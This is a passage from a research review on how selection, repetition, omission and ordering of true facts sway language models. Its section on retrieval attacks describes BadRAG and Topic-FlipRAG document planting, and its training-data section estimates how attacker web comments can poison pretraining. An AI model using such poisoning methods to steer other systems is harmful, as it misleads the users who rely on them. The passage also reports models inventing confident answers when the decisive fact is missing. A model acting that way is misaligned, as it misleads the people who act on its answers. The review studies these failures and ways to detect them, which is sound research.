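With all the documents in view, four models agreed with the majority of the documents on 68% to 73% of questions. The documents persuaded them less often than that, since the models changed only 10.4% to 21.5% of their original answers after reading. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, agreed with the majority 69% of the time but changed only 12.1% of its answers. At least 57% of its answers must already have matched the majority, perhaps because it had learned from similar web pages in training.

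To study repetition, Naphade took 200 questions and gave each model only documents that opposed its original answer. These were either all different documents or another model's paraphrases of a single document. Naphade added up to ten documents and recorded whether the answer changed and how many documents it took.

| Model | Changed by different documents | Changed by paraphrases of one document | Average number needed, different / paraphrased |
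|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% | 1.52 / 2.01 |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% | 1.44 / 2.24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% | 1.27 / 1.67 |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% | 1.34 / 1.95 |

A paraphrase contains no new evidence. If five websites reprint Northfield's announcement about late diagnoses, a careful reader should count it once, because the reports aren't independent. But when paraphrases changed a model's answer, it took about two on average, so in many cases a later copy changed the answer when the first hadn't. This is good evidence that models treat repetition as support. People also tend to believe repeated statements, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect.

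Naphade goes further and concludes that paraphrases persuade models more than independent evidence does. The table is consistent with this conclusion, but also with other explanations. The questions have fewer than five documents on each side on average, so the different documents would often have run out long before ten, while the paraphrasing model could always write more. About three-quarters of the GroupQA documents are also weak evidence according to the labelling model's ratings. For example, one of the "no" documents on whether diamond mining helps local economies is an entry from a list of references. A set of different documents could therefore include several that hardly address the question, while every paraphrase of a relevant document is relevant. A fairer comparison would use equal numbers of documents of equal quality.

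When the models first read one document from each side, they changed their answers less often and needed more new documents to do so. In Llama 3.1 70B, the effect of paraphrases also weakened faster than that of different documents. Paraphrases still swayed some smaller models more easily than different documents did.

Naphade also reports that larger models shift less when they read documents, but the measure behind this claim is doubtful. It is described as the average size of the shift in the probability of answering "yes", which is only 0.0074 for Llama. This nearly equals the change in Llama's average probability, from 0.681 to 0.688, in which shifts towards "yes" and "no" cancel out. An average shift that small is hard to reconcile with 12.1% of answers changing.

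Asking a model what influenced it was not a reliable check. Naphade removed the documents one at a time to find which had most affected Llama's answer, and asked Llama to name that document. Llama was right on 26% of questions, compared with about 11% for guessing among nine documents. Step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference to the answers, but this was a weak test because the prompt asked for reasoning only after the model had given its first answer.

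GroupQA is more useful for showing how the number of documents affects a model's answer than for judging the effect of neutral text. Its paragraphs come from the open web, some are false, and each had to support "yes" or "no" to be included. An administrator's search for information on the scanner might return mostly documents that Naphade would have discarded as neutral.

### Earlier attacks on retrieval

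Security researchers had already used selection as an attack. In BadRAG (Xue et al., 2024), an attacker plants documents that a retriever returns only for questions on a chosen subject. One mode of the attack, called selective-fact, used true but one-sided material, which a model trained to reject false or abusive text would have no reason to reject. The model's answers about the subject became more negative. This was an early demonstration that an attacker could steer a RAG system using only true statements. However, the attacker chose material for its sentiment, so the effect of the facts is hard to separate from that of the tone.

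Topic-FlipRAG, an attack that Gong and colleagues described in 2025, altered documents so that answers to many questions on a topic would lean the same way. Earlier attacks had mostly targeted single questions, so a user who asked a related question might have received a normal answer. With Topic-FlipRAG, a user who checked one answer against another would become more confident in the attacker's view. But the altered documents expressed opinions, so the attack is an example of stance poisoning, the planting of documents that support one side. Its results therefore don't show whether a selection of neutral facts would be as effective.

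### Selection in training data

A model's first selection of text happens in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of documents, most of them from the web. Outsiders can add to that collection. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment posted under a web page would end up in the training data. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced comments in stored copies of pages and ran the result through the filters used for an open dataset called Dolma 3. They found comments on 3.4% of pages. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the inserted comments, and 5.5% of those passed the filters:

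0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

About 0.13% of web pages could therefore carry an attacker's comment into the training data. For comparison, Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3. The estimate depends on one set of filters and assumes sites don't block automated comments, so a real attacker might reach considerably fewer pages.

Graf and colleagues then trained small models, with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that contained a little text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. When one token (a word or part of a word) in 100,000 came from the added text, this rate rose by 3 to 11 percentage points. At one in 1,000, it rose by 19 to 21 points.

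Most of the effect disappeared after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. At the higher dose, it fell from 18.6 points to 7.4 in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest. If the remaining effect kept shrinking with model size, such insertions would have little effect on the much larger models that people use. But the tests covered only three pairs of companies, with 20 new examples for each, so small remaining effects would be hard to detect.

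The inserted text was neither neutral nor reliably factual. The researchers wrote it to favour one company, with sentences such as "Citroen is the better brand for rural driving and rough roads" and claims about what pilots prefer or which vaccine has fewer side effects. Graf and colleagues took their company pairs from earlier work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, which also tried to create an explicit preference. These experiments show that repeated opinions in the training data can change a model's preferences, but they don't test the effect of selecting true facts. To test that, researchers could train two otherwise identical models on the same topic, one on an even mix of favourable and unfavourable findings in plain prose and the other on mostly favourable ones.

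Graf and colleagues also studied the effect of developers using a language model to rewrite web text before training. Rewriting removed most of the planted gibberish and repeated commands, but about two-thirds of the claims favouring a company remained.

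## Leaving out a fact the reader needs

A document can give both sides and still lack the fact that matters most. Suppose the eye department sends the hospital board a new memo with nine of the ten findings on the scanner, all five in its favour and four of the five against. The memo omits the finding that six of every ten patients the scanner flagged did not have the disease. If 40 in every 1,000 patients have the disease, the scanner finds 36 of them and also flags 54 healthy people. A board that would reject the scanner over this many false alarms might buy it after reading the memo.

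An editor could repair a one-sided mix with any of several sets of facts, but the nine-finding memo specifically needs the false alarms. A tool that counts favourable and adverse findings would not detect the omission, because five against four is nearly balanced.

### Why readers miss a gap

An omission is harder to catch than a false statement because the text contains nothing for the reader to check. The sentence on scanning time directly follows the one on detection, and a reader will notice the gap only if they expect something there. Someone who has worked with screening tests knows that they both miss cases and raise false alarms, and will look for both kinds of error. A board member who knows only budgets will look for the price and be satisfied once they find it.

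*Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that good judgement about individual facts isn't enough to catch an omission. Imagine a reviewer who can ask an infallible expert whether any finding belongs in a memo, but has to name the finding first. Two hospital files both contain everything in the memo, but only one also has a figure for false alarms. Unless the reviewer thinks of false alarms, the expert's answers will be the same for both files, so the reviewer can never conclude that the memo is complete. Knowing that the file holds ten findings would let the reviewer work out that one is missing, but not which one. Even a sceptical reader who treats an omission as bad news has to know what kind of information is missing.

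Chen and colleagues also tested language models as reviewers. They took 240 lists of words that fit a given meaning, and either added two wrong words to a list or removed two right ones. A 14-billion-parameter model caught 86% of the added words but restored 15% of the removed ones. A 72-billion-parameter model restored 38%, but it also proposed more than five unsupported words for each complete list.

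GPT-5.1 did better on an easier version with an exact rule and all 15 candidate words shown. It caught 94% of additions and restored 64% of omissions. But it also proposed additions to 54% of the complete lists, so much of its success with omissions could come from a general tendency to add words.

### AbsenceBench

*AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of whether models notice missing text, gives them far more help than the board has. It shows models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines or numbers deleted, then asks for the missing items. The 4,302 documents are poems, number sequences and code changes from the programming site GitHub. A simple program that compares two texts could find every deletion.

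The score, F1, combines precision, the share of the listed items that really are missing, with recall, the share of the missing items that the model lists:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

If ten lines are missing and a model lists twelve, nine of them correctly, its precision is 75%, its recall is 90% and its F1 is 82%. The table shows five of the 14 models.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes | Average |
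|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

Three models also had to find inserted lines, and they scored about 99.5 on poems and at least 86.2 on code. This comparison probably exaggerates how much harder it is to find omitted lines, because the inserted lines came from Harry Potter and would stand out in a poem or in code even to a model that hadn't seen the original.

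Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which a language model uses earlier text. Each input token has a key, a list of numbers that acts as a label. As the model processes a new token, it compares that token's query, another list of numbers, with the earlier keys and draws most on the tokens whose keys match best. A deleted line has no tokens and therefore no keys to match.

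To test this, they marked each deletion with the words "missing line". Average F1 rose from 66.9 to 83.3 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 35.5 to 52.1 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40.2 to 62.1 for Llama 4 Maverick. The result fits the explanation but doesn't establish it, because showing where to look would help any reader, whatever mechanism it used.

Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, so they may do poorly at detecting that a memo leaves out just one finding. Part of the drop may be arithmetic, since a few wrong guesses reduce precision more when there are few right answers to find.

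Newer models do much better on parts of the test. The benchmark's own page, *Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing*, still listed only the original 14 models in June 2026. But *Croissant Tasks* (2026), which proposes a standard format for describing AI evaluations, had AI agents rebuild the benchmark in two ways. Claude 4 Sonnet scored 98.6 on poems and 100 on numbers in both versions. These scores are not directly comparable with the original ones, because the agents ran the examples in batches, checked the output and repeated some batches. The overall scores for the two versions were 71 and 59 before the agents took these steps, and 96 and 92 afterwards.

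On code changes, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 45 in one version and 23 in the other, although it named more than 90% of the missing lines in both. The scores were low mostly because it also named lines that weren't missing. It listed 13 or 26 lines per example, when fewer than four were missing on average.

A model can now find nearly every gap in a poem if it also has the full poem. Fu and colleagues warn that even a perfect score would not show that models handle omission well in general, because in practice readers seldom have the original, and what is missing is often an idea rather than a line.

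### Model judges and clinical notes

Medical notes are a more realistic test. AI scribes listen to a consultation and draft the doctor's note. In three published audits, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the scribes' errors. Companies often check such notes with a model judge, a second language model that reads the full transcript and the note and reports problems, but has no correct note to compare with.

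*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well these judges work. The researchers listed the facts each transcript established, repaired the note until it contained them, and made flawed copies. In the main test, 293 copies lacked one fact and 202 had one fact added or altered. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge rated the flawed note below the complete one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The researchers varied what the judge checked, how it answered and how many times they asked it.

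| What the judge checks | Answer | Times asked | Added or altered fact | Omitted fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 1 | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Accuracy | Yes or no | 8 | 0.904 | 0.509 |
| Accuracy | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.911 | 0.549 |
| Accuracy | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.944 | 0.582 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 1 | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Accuracy and completeness | Yes or no | 8 | 0.869 | 0.591 |
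| Accuracy and completeness | 0 to 10 | 1 | 0.895 | 0.585 |
| Accuracy and completeness | 0 to 10 | 8 | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The top four rows are weak evidence of how well judges can spot omissions, because nobody had asked those judges to look for them. The judges in the bottom four rows were explicitly told to check completeness, and they still scored only 0.54 to 0.63 on omissions, compared with 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered facts.

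In practice, a judge sees only one version of a note and has to decide whether to flag it. The judge in the last row flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the complete ones, a difference that chance could explain. The yes-or-no judges that checked completeness flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the complete ones.

The judge in the last row scored somewhat higher when the missing fact was critical (0.683) than when it was supporting (0.586) or peripheral (0.568). Whether any trace of the fact remained made a larger difference. The score was 0.690 when the fact was completely gone, 0.607 when a fragment survived and 0.526 when the fact was restated elsewhere in the note. For example, a note might omit a finding from "examination" but still cite it in the diagnosis. Such a note has lost less information, but 55 of the 61 restatements were under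 a different heading, where a doctor who read only the relevant part would miss them.

Several ordinary remedies failed. The researchers' working judge was instructed not to count omissions as errors, and deleting that instruction changed the score from 0.518 to 0.505. Telling the judge to report omissions raised the score only to 0.556. An automatic search for better prompts produced no gain on new notes.

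A Google Gemini model used as a judge showed the same gap between detecting added facts and omitted ones. In one design, though, it flagged about a fifth of the notes with omissions and under 4% of the complete ones, so the poor results on single notes may depend on the model. In a separate study of messages to patients, physicians caught omissions about as often as errors, between a quarter and a third of each, which suggests that not all reviewers have this gap.

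### What restored detection

Fox and colleagues got better results by replacing the question "Is anything missing?" with a separate question about each important fact. One model call, which is given the transcript but not the note, lists these facts. The judge then checks whether the note contains each one. The table compares this method with others on 131 omissions that the researchers had kept out of the prompt search.

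| Method | Score on omissions |
|---|---|
| One overall score for the note | 0.570 |
| One overall score, with the list of facts in the prompt | 0.634 |
| One overall score, with time to reason | 0.670 |
| One overall score, with both | 0.699 |
| A separate answer for each fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about a third of the improvement from 0.570 to 0.786. The rest seems to come from requiring the judge to give an answer on each fact.

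Averaging those answers into a completeness score hides a single omission, because one missing fact among about 38 barely moves the average. Complete notes averaged 0.953 and notes with an omission averaged 0.929. Flagging a note if any critical fact was absent worked better, catching 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagging 2.7% of the complete ones. A single prompt that told the model to list the facts and then check each one, and gave it room to reason, caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

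Both methods still miss most omissions. When a restatement survived elsewhere in the note, the fact-by-fact rule caught none of 57 omissions and the single prompt caught four. On 261 notes from commercial scribes, the rule flagged 22% of the notes in which a panel had found no fault, and the prompt flagged 44%. Some of those notes may have had omissions that the panel missed. A stricter threshold brought the single prompt back to a 32% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate.

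The test may also favour the fact-by-fact method, because the researchers built their notes in much the same way, by listing facts from transcripts. This is less of a worry because a cruder method with different prompts did about as well. A physician who did not know which method had produced each verdict also agreed with the fact-by-fact method in all ten disputed cases, but that physician had co-written the paper.

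### Answering as if nothing were missing

An AI assistant that doesn't notice that a fact is missing is likely to answer anyway. If the administrator asks whether to buy the scanner and the memo gives no figure for false alarms, a careful assistant would ask for one or abstain (decline to give a definite answer). *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Kirichenko and colleagues, measures how often models abstain. *TIAR* (2026), which tries to train models to abstain, describes the benchmark as 20 datasets covering six situations, including questions with a false premise and questions whose context lacks necessary information.

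*Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) describes a study whose main result was that training models to reason reduced abstention by 24% on average, and that larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. This is possibly because such training usually rewards a correct final answer and gives no credit for saying that the question has no answer. Lou and Shin also cite Joren and colleagues' finding that leading models often invented an answer when their documents were insufficient, and grew more confident as they received more material that still didn't contain the answer. A long memo without the decisive fact could therefore be worse than a short one. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may abstain more readily.

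The person asking may leave out a needed fact without meaning to. Lou and Shin are concerned with people who go to court without a lawyer, and a survey of American federal courts found that such people's filings often leave out important facts. A tenant who asks a chatbot about an eviction may not mention the date on the notice because nothing suggests that it matters. A lawyer would ask for the date. If a model assumes a typical date instead, its advice will read just as well but may be wrong.

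Models can also be too cautious about missing facts. If a patient's allergy record doesn't mention penicillin, the right answer to whether the patient is allergic to it is "no" when the record is complete and "unknown" when it isn't. *ClosureBench* (2026) keeps the record the same and changes only the statement about its completeness. Models tended to answer "unknown" even when the prompt described the relevant part as complete, and some then asked for more information when they should have refused a request. Most questions have the same answer either way, so a system that ignored the statement would still score 70% overall.

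### Checklists and reference records

These results suggest giving the model an explicit record of what should be present, ideally a full source to compare with. *OmitEHR* (2026), a system for checking AI-written summaries of hospital stays, ranks every sentence in the patient's record by importance, keeps the top 100 and checks whether the summary covers each one.

A board that has only the memo cannot do this, but it can use a general checklist for proposals to buy a screening test. Applied to the enthusiast's original memo, without its evaluative language, the checklist might look like this:

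| Question | Answer in the memo |
|---|---|
| How many cases does the test miss? | One in ten |
| How many of the patients it flags are healthy? | None given |
| How many cases does the present examination detect? | None given |
| Who paid for the trial? | None given |
| What happened at hospitals that did not buy it? | None given |
| What does it cost? | $400,000, plus $60,000 a year |

The four blanks are the adverse findings the memo left out. A blank gives an AI assistant something specific to search for, ask about or mention in its answer, though it doesn't show that the writer hid anything.

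The table works so well because its author already knew what was missing. Someone has to write a checklist in advance, and language models are unreliable at writing complete lists. In tests by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.1 without reasoning scored an F1 of 0.93 when it judged words one at a time by a simple rule, but 0.67 when it had to list all the words that fitted. Reasoning raised the second score to 0.98, but that task had an exact rule, and no such rule defines everything a hospital board should know.

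Making the list longer helps only up to a point. One method Fox and colleagues tried checked about 62 facts per consultation and flagged 98.7% of the complete notes, because even a good note leaves out minor details. A useful checklist therefore has to rank facts by importance, and judgements of importance vary. When two leading models graded the importance of the same medical details, their agreement was 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another pair, given written grading rules, reached 0.66.

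Checklists are least useful for unusual facts and new kinds of questions. For example, a standard checklist for screening tests probably wouldn't cover fires. If another country had recalled the scanner because its battery caught fire, the board would learn of the recall only if someone searched beyond the memo.

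## The order in which facts are presented

Even when a board receives all ten findings on the scanner, the writer decides which one it reads first. When Giannouris and colleagues gave models a goal, the models kept almost the same facts but moved the favourable ones earlier. Reordering helps the writer only if it changes what readers conclude.

### When order should make no difference

With the earlier ratios of 2 for a favourable finding and ½ for an adverse one, the edited memo gives these odds when the price, its one adverse finding, comes last and when it comes first:

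2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × ½ = 16

½ × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16

Because multiplication gives the same result in any order, a reader whose final belief changes when the order of the findings changes has made a mistake with at least one order. Researchers can detect this mistake without knowing whether the scanner is worth buying.

The ratios aren't fixed when one finding alters the meaning of another. On its own, the scanner's 90% might double the odds, and the present examination's 92% might halve them. A reader who sees the 92% first halves the odds, and the 90% then adds nothing. A reader who sees the 90% first doubles the odds, then has to divide them by four on seeing the 92%, once to undo the doubling and once to halve the original odds. Both end at half the original odds, so the order doesn't affect the result, provided that the second reader reconsiders the 90%.

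The order of facts should change a reader's conclusion only when the order itself carries information. Reports usually give events in the order they happened, so a writer can use that order to suggest that one event caused another. Readers may also assume that the most important fact comes first.

### Primacy and recency in people

A primacy effect occurs when early information influences the final judgment more than later information does, and a recency effect occurs when later information has more influence. The classic demonstration of primacy is in Asch's *Forming Impressions of Personality* (1946). One group of 34 people heard that someone was intelligent, industrious, impulsive, critical, stubborn and envious. Another group of 24 heard the same words in reverse order. Most of the first group described an able person with some shortcomings, while most of the second described someone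 whose serious difficulties hindered their abilities.

Asch thought that the first words set a direction and that listeners interpreted the later ones to fit it. "Impulsive" and "critical" took on a favourable sense after "intelligent" and an unfavourable one after "envious". In another experiment, 52 people heard the first three words as a description of one person and the last three as a description of another. When Asch then told them that both lists described the same person, 32 had difficulty forming a single impression. Only 9 of 24 people who had heard all six words together reported difficulty.

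When Asch read the list in both orders to another 24 people, 10 said their impression stayed the same. Some of these 10 said they had waited to hear the whole list before forming an impression. Asch's words also express praise and blame, so the experiment shows that the order of a fixed set of evaluative words can change an impression, but it doesn't show whether the same is true of neutral findings.

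*The Primacy Effect in Impression Formation* (Sullivan, 2019) tested whether the primacy effect occurs because listeners assume that speakers put the most important information first, which would make the effect reasonable. FORRT's *Forming impressions of personality*, a record of attempts to replicate Asch's work, lists the outcome as mixed. It reports that Sullivan found a small primacy effect but no evidence for this explanation. The effect may also depend on the use of word lists. *There is no primacy effect in interpersonal perception* (2020) analysed judgments of people's actual behaviour in a series of situations and found that later judgments were more closely related to the overall impression.

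### The belief-adjustment model

Human studies generally agree that order matters, but, as *Opinion Dynamics with Confirmation Bias* notes, they disagree about whether the first or the last opinion has the advantage. In 1992 the psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed a model that allows for both. In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief and adjusts it as each new item arrives:

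*S*ₖ = *S*ₖ₋₁ + *w*ₖ[*s*(*x*ₖ) − *R*]

*S*ₖ is the belief after item *k*, from 0 to 1. *s*(*x*ₖ) is the person's assessment of the item, *R* is the reference point for that assessment, and *w*ₖ is the weight of the adjustment. When people treat each item as evidence for or against a claim, *R* is 0 and *s*(*x*ₖ) runs from −1 to 1. The weight then depends on the current belief:

- for a favourable item, *w*ₖ = β(1 − *S*ₖ₋₁)
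- for an unfavourable item, *w*ₖ = α*S*ₖ₋₁

The constants α and β measure the person's sensitivity to bad and good news respectively. In *Information Sequence, Response Mode and Asset Valuation Judgment*, Ibrahim and Shehata call the result a contrast or surprise effect, in which a stronger current belief falls more after bad news and rises less after good news.

This contrast produces a recency effect. Let α and β both be 1, and let the two items have strengths of ⅓ and −⅓. For a reader who starts at ½, the positive item alone would double the odds, and the negative item alone would halve them.

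- Good news first: ½ rises to ⅔, then falls by a third of ⅔, to 4/9, or 44%.
- Bad news first: ½ falls to ⅓, then rises by a third of the remaining ⅔, to 5/9, or 56%.

Bayes' rule gives 50% in both cases. The gap widens with the six findings in the edited memo. The enthusiast put the price last, which is the worst place for it under the model. A board member who follows the model ends at 62% with the price last and at 91% with it first, whereas Bayes' rule gives 94% either way.

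That prediction applies to readers who revise their belief after every item. If people read a short, simple series and judge only at the end, the model predicts primacy, because the early items set an anchor and the later ones adjust it too little. Asch's listeners, who heard six words before describing anyone, fit this case. A board that reads a one-page memo and then votes probably does too, so the same order could favor the memo's early facts or its late ones, depending on whether the board judges at the end or as it reads. This also makes the model harder to test, since a researcher has to know how people are processing the items before predicting the direction of the effect.

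### Order effects in language models

Whether evidence arrives all at once or in pieces can also affect a language model's beliefs. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same coin flips, either in a single prompt or one at a time in a conversation. The smaller models could reach visibly different beliefs in the two formats, but the difference shrank in larger models.

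*Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (Ma, 2025) found a primacy effect in news summaries, which tended to be closest in meaning to the article the model read first. Ma assembled 40 sets of three articles about abortion, one supporting abortion rights, one opposing them and one neutral. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a neutral overview of each set for each of the six possible article orders. Ma then compared the overviews with the articles using BERTScore, which measures similarity of meaning between words in context. Articles scored 0.021 to 0.038 higher when they came first than when they came second or third, with no reliable difference between second and third. Position explained about 4% to 7% of the variation in scores.

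Two other measures, of shared wording and factual consistency, showed no significant effect. The overviews may therefore have drawn on the first article's vocabulary and framing without reporting more of its facts. But Ma's test did not compare the same article in different positions, which probably made it less sensitive, so it could have missed small effects on these two measures. The study also used only one model and one topic, and not all of its articles were written neutrally.

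Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, came closer to isolating the effect of a single fact's position. They gave models summaries of biological experiments and recorded each model's stated probability that a hypothesis was true. They placed one strong, relevant result at position 1, 4, 7 or 10 in a list of ten results and kept the other nine, all neutral, in the same order.

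They measured belief in decibans, a logarithmic scale for odds:

change in decibans = 10 × log₁₀(new odds ÷ old odds)

Ten decibans multiply the odds by ten, three roughly double them, and one multiplies them by 1.26. The table gives each model's belief when the strong result came first, minus its average belief when it came later. The last column shows how that difference would change a belief of 50%. The three Ibis0 models are versions of Qwen3 that the researchers trained to give accurate probabilities.

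| Model | Advantage of first place, in decibans | A belief of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Ibis0 (classifier) | +1.01 | 55.8% |
| Qwen3, without reasoning | +0.69 | 54.0% |
| Qwen3, with reasoning | +0.20 | 51.2% |
| Ibis0, without reasoning | +0.18 | 51.0% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | −0.03 | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | −0.27 | 48.4% |
| Ibis0, with reasoning | −0.27 | 48.4% |

These effects are small, and the one for GPT-5.6-sol is indistinguishable from zero. Reasoning before answering lowered the advantage of first place by about half a deciban in both Qwen3 and Ibis0. The Ibis0 classifier had the largest order effect even though it made the best forecasts overall. The strong result appeared only alongside neutral ones, so a memo with findings on both sides could produce larger effects.

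Fitch (2026), in *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, gave a small model, Gemma 4-e4b, two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and had it choose between them. In the main comparison, one text was presented as an official guideline and the other as a newer team update. Fitch swapped both the order of the texts and the word that each recommended. If only the order had been swapped, a model that tended to choose the word "Waterfall" would have seemed to prefer whichever source recommended it.

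Fitch reported the effects in nats, a natural-logarithm scale on which one nat multiplies the odds by 2.72 and equals about 4.3 decibans. Source wording moved answers by 1.05 nats towards the newer update, and position moved them by 0.27 nats towards the first text. Both figures are measured from a neutral midpoint, so moving a text from second place to first shifts answers towards it by about 0.53 nats, or 2.3 decibans. If the model had no other preference, it would choose the update's word 79% of the time when the update came first and 69% of the time when it came second.

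Fitch concludes that framing has about four times as much effect as position. But some of the framing effect may be good judgment, since a newer update often should override an older guideline, while the effect of position is an error. The ratio also applies to only one wording of the texts. In all ten versions of the test, the model favoured the first text on average, by 0.17 to 0.88 nats. The effect was largest when the two texts were identical apart from the recommended word. The study used only 13 word pairs, all from project management, so it provides little evidence about other models or longer documents.

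### Restating and reorganising the evidence

Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026), in *What Counts as Evidence?*, tested order on a larger scale in October 2026. They wrote 500 fictional scenarios with conflicting reports, for example about which cabinet held a binder. Each report stated when the event happened and when the message arrived, so the order of the paragraphs carried no information. The order effect is the change, in percentage points, in how often a model chose an answer when its supporting report moved from second place to first.

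In the 300 most tightly controlled scenarios, InternVL3.5-14B chose an answer 39.4 points more often when the report supporting it came first. Qwen3.5-27B chose it 43.7 points less often, which is a recency effect. A smaller, 9-billion-parameter Qwen model showed a primacy effect, so the direction can differ even within a model family. Among the commercial models, GPT-5.4 had a recency effect of 13.8 points, while the effect for GPT-6 Sol was only 0.2 points. A writer who doesn't know which model will read a document therefore can't be sure whether to put the best fact first or last, and for some recent models the order may hardly matter.

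The researchers then inserted text immediately before the final question and repeated the test on three Qwen models, using all 500 scenarios. One version restated the relevant facts about sources, evidence and times in prose. Another put the same facts into an evidence ledger, organised by source and by which reports shared the same evidence. A third added a rule to the ledger for weighing evidence, with an instruction not to let the order of the text decide the answer. A sham version added irrelevant text of similar length, to measure the effect of adding any text at all.

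| Text before the question | Qwen3.5-27B (recency) | Qwen3.6-27B (recency) | Qwen3.5-9B (primacy) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.8 | 26.7 | 16.7 |
| Sham | 16.0 | 11.7 | 34.9 |
| Facts restated | 6.6 | 3.3 | 26.4 |
| Evidence ledger | 2.1 | 2.2 | 26.5 |
| Ledger and rule | 1.7 | 1.4 | 26.1 |

Restating the facts nearly eliminated the order effect in the two larger models. But the sham version, which used irrelevant text, produced 73% of that reduction in Qwen3.5-27B and 64% in Qwen3.6-27B. Without this comparison, the whole reduction would have looked like a benefit of clearer evidence. Organising the facts into a ledger reliably reduced the order effect further only in Qwen3.5-27B, and the rule had no reliable influence on it in any model.

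The smaller model got worse with every addition. The sham text may have weakened any advantage the last report had by separating it from the question. That would explain all three sham-text results, in which recency fell in the larger models and an existing primacy effect grew stronger in the smaller one. The experiment did not test this explanation. Random variation is an unlikely alternative, since repeating the original prompts changed at most 1.4% of the answers.

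A smaller order effect also doesn't mean a model is using the evidence better. In another part of the experiment, Zhang and colleagues swapped the track records of two disagreeing sources. With the sham text, both larger models' answers barely changed after the swap. Restating the facts made the answers change more, and adding the rule to the ledger increased the change much further, to about 65 points. The rule therefore helped the models weigh sources, even though it did little to reduce the order effect.

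### Averaging over several orders

The usual remedy is to ask the model the same question with the material in several orders and average the answers. *AnyJev Technical Report* (2026) shows when this works exactly. Suppose a model's score for option *i* in position *j* is the sum of two parts:

score = *c*ᵢ + *b*ⱼ

Here *c*ᵢ depends only on the option and *b*ⱼ only on its position. With ten options, the system can use ten rotations, each moving the first option of the previous order to the end. Every option then occupies every position once and receives the same total from *b*, so the bias cancels. The scores must be log probabilities, because averaging the probabilities themselves does not cancel the bias exactly.

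Averaging a model's output over ten shuffles of the same items takes ten passes instead of one. Trying every order of ten items would take 3,628,800 passes. *Learning from Emptiness* (2026) compared averaging over ten shuffles with estimating the model's preference for each position and subtracting it. On a small model that ranked documents, subtraction did as well or better and needed only one additional pass.

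Averaging over several orders can be worth the extra runs when the bias is strong. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested this on models that graded answers by choosing from a list of scores. Averaging over ten balanced orders of the list gave better results than one fixed order in 8 of 12 cases and never worse ones, and random shuffles did about as well. But a few shuffles may not make the answer stable. In *Replacing Training with Memory* (2026), a model picked the best of eight candidate database queries. Even after averaging, its choice was consistent across starting orders only 23% to 33% of the time, depending on the method.

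Rotation also keeps most neighbouring sentences together. If one sentence in a ten-sentence memo says that Northfield bought the scanner and the next says that its late diagnoses fell, nine of the ten rotations keep them together in that order. Random shuffles would separate them more often. But shuffling whole documents doesn't change the order within each one, and shuffling sentences would break references such as "at one of them" and could scramble a timeline that the reader needs.

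Order can have an effect before the model answers. Many retrieval systems use a reranker, a model that sorts the documents from a search and decides which to keep. *How Calibration Content Shapes Attention-Based Reranking* (2026) shuffled the input to one kind of reranker and measured how closely the resulting rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means identical. Agreement was at most 0.285. Correcting for position roughly doubled it but still left it far from 1. If the reranker drops the document on false alarms because of its place in the list, averaging over different orders of the remaining documents cannot restore it.

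Averaging over orders can give a stable answer that is still wrong. In the belief-adjustment example, moving the price through all six places in the memo and averaging the results gives 80%, while Bayes' rule gives 94%. Igoe and colleagues found a similar problem in real models. They showed each model a result supporting a hypothesis, a matching result against it, and then the pair in both orders. They averaged the two orders to cancel order effects. In Qwen3 without reasoning, the effect of the pair still differed from the sum of the separate effects by 7.5 decibans, enough to multiply or divide the odds by more than five. In GPT-5.6-sol, the difference was only 0.3 decibans.

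## Connections the reader infers between true statements

A writer can suggest a causal connection between two true statements just by putting them side by side. In the edited hospital memo, two true statements about Northfield suggest that the scanner reduced late diagnoses, but even together they don't establish that.

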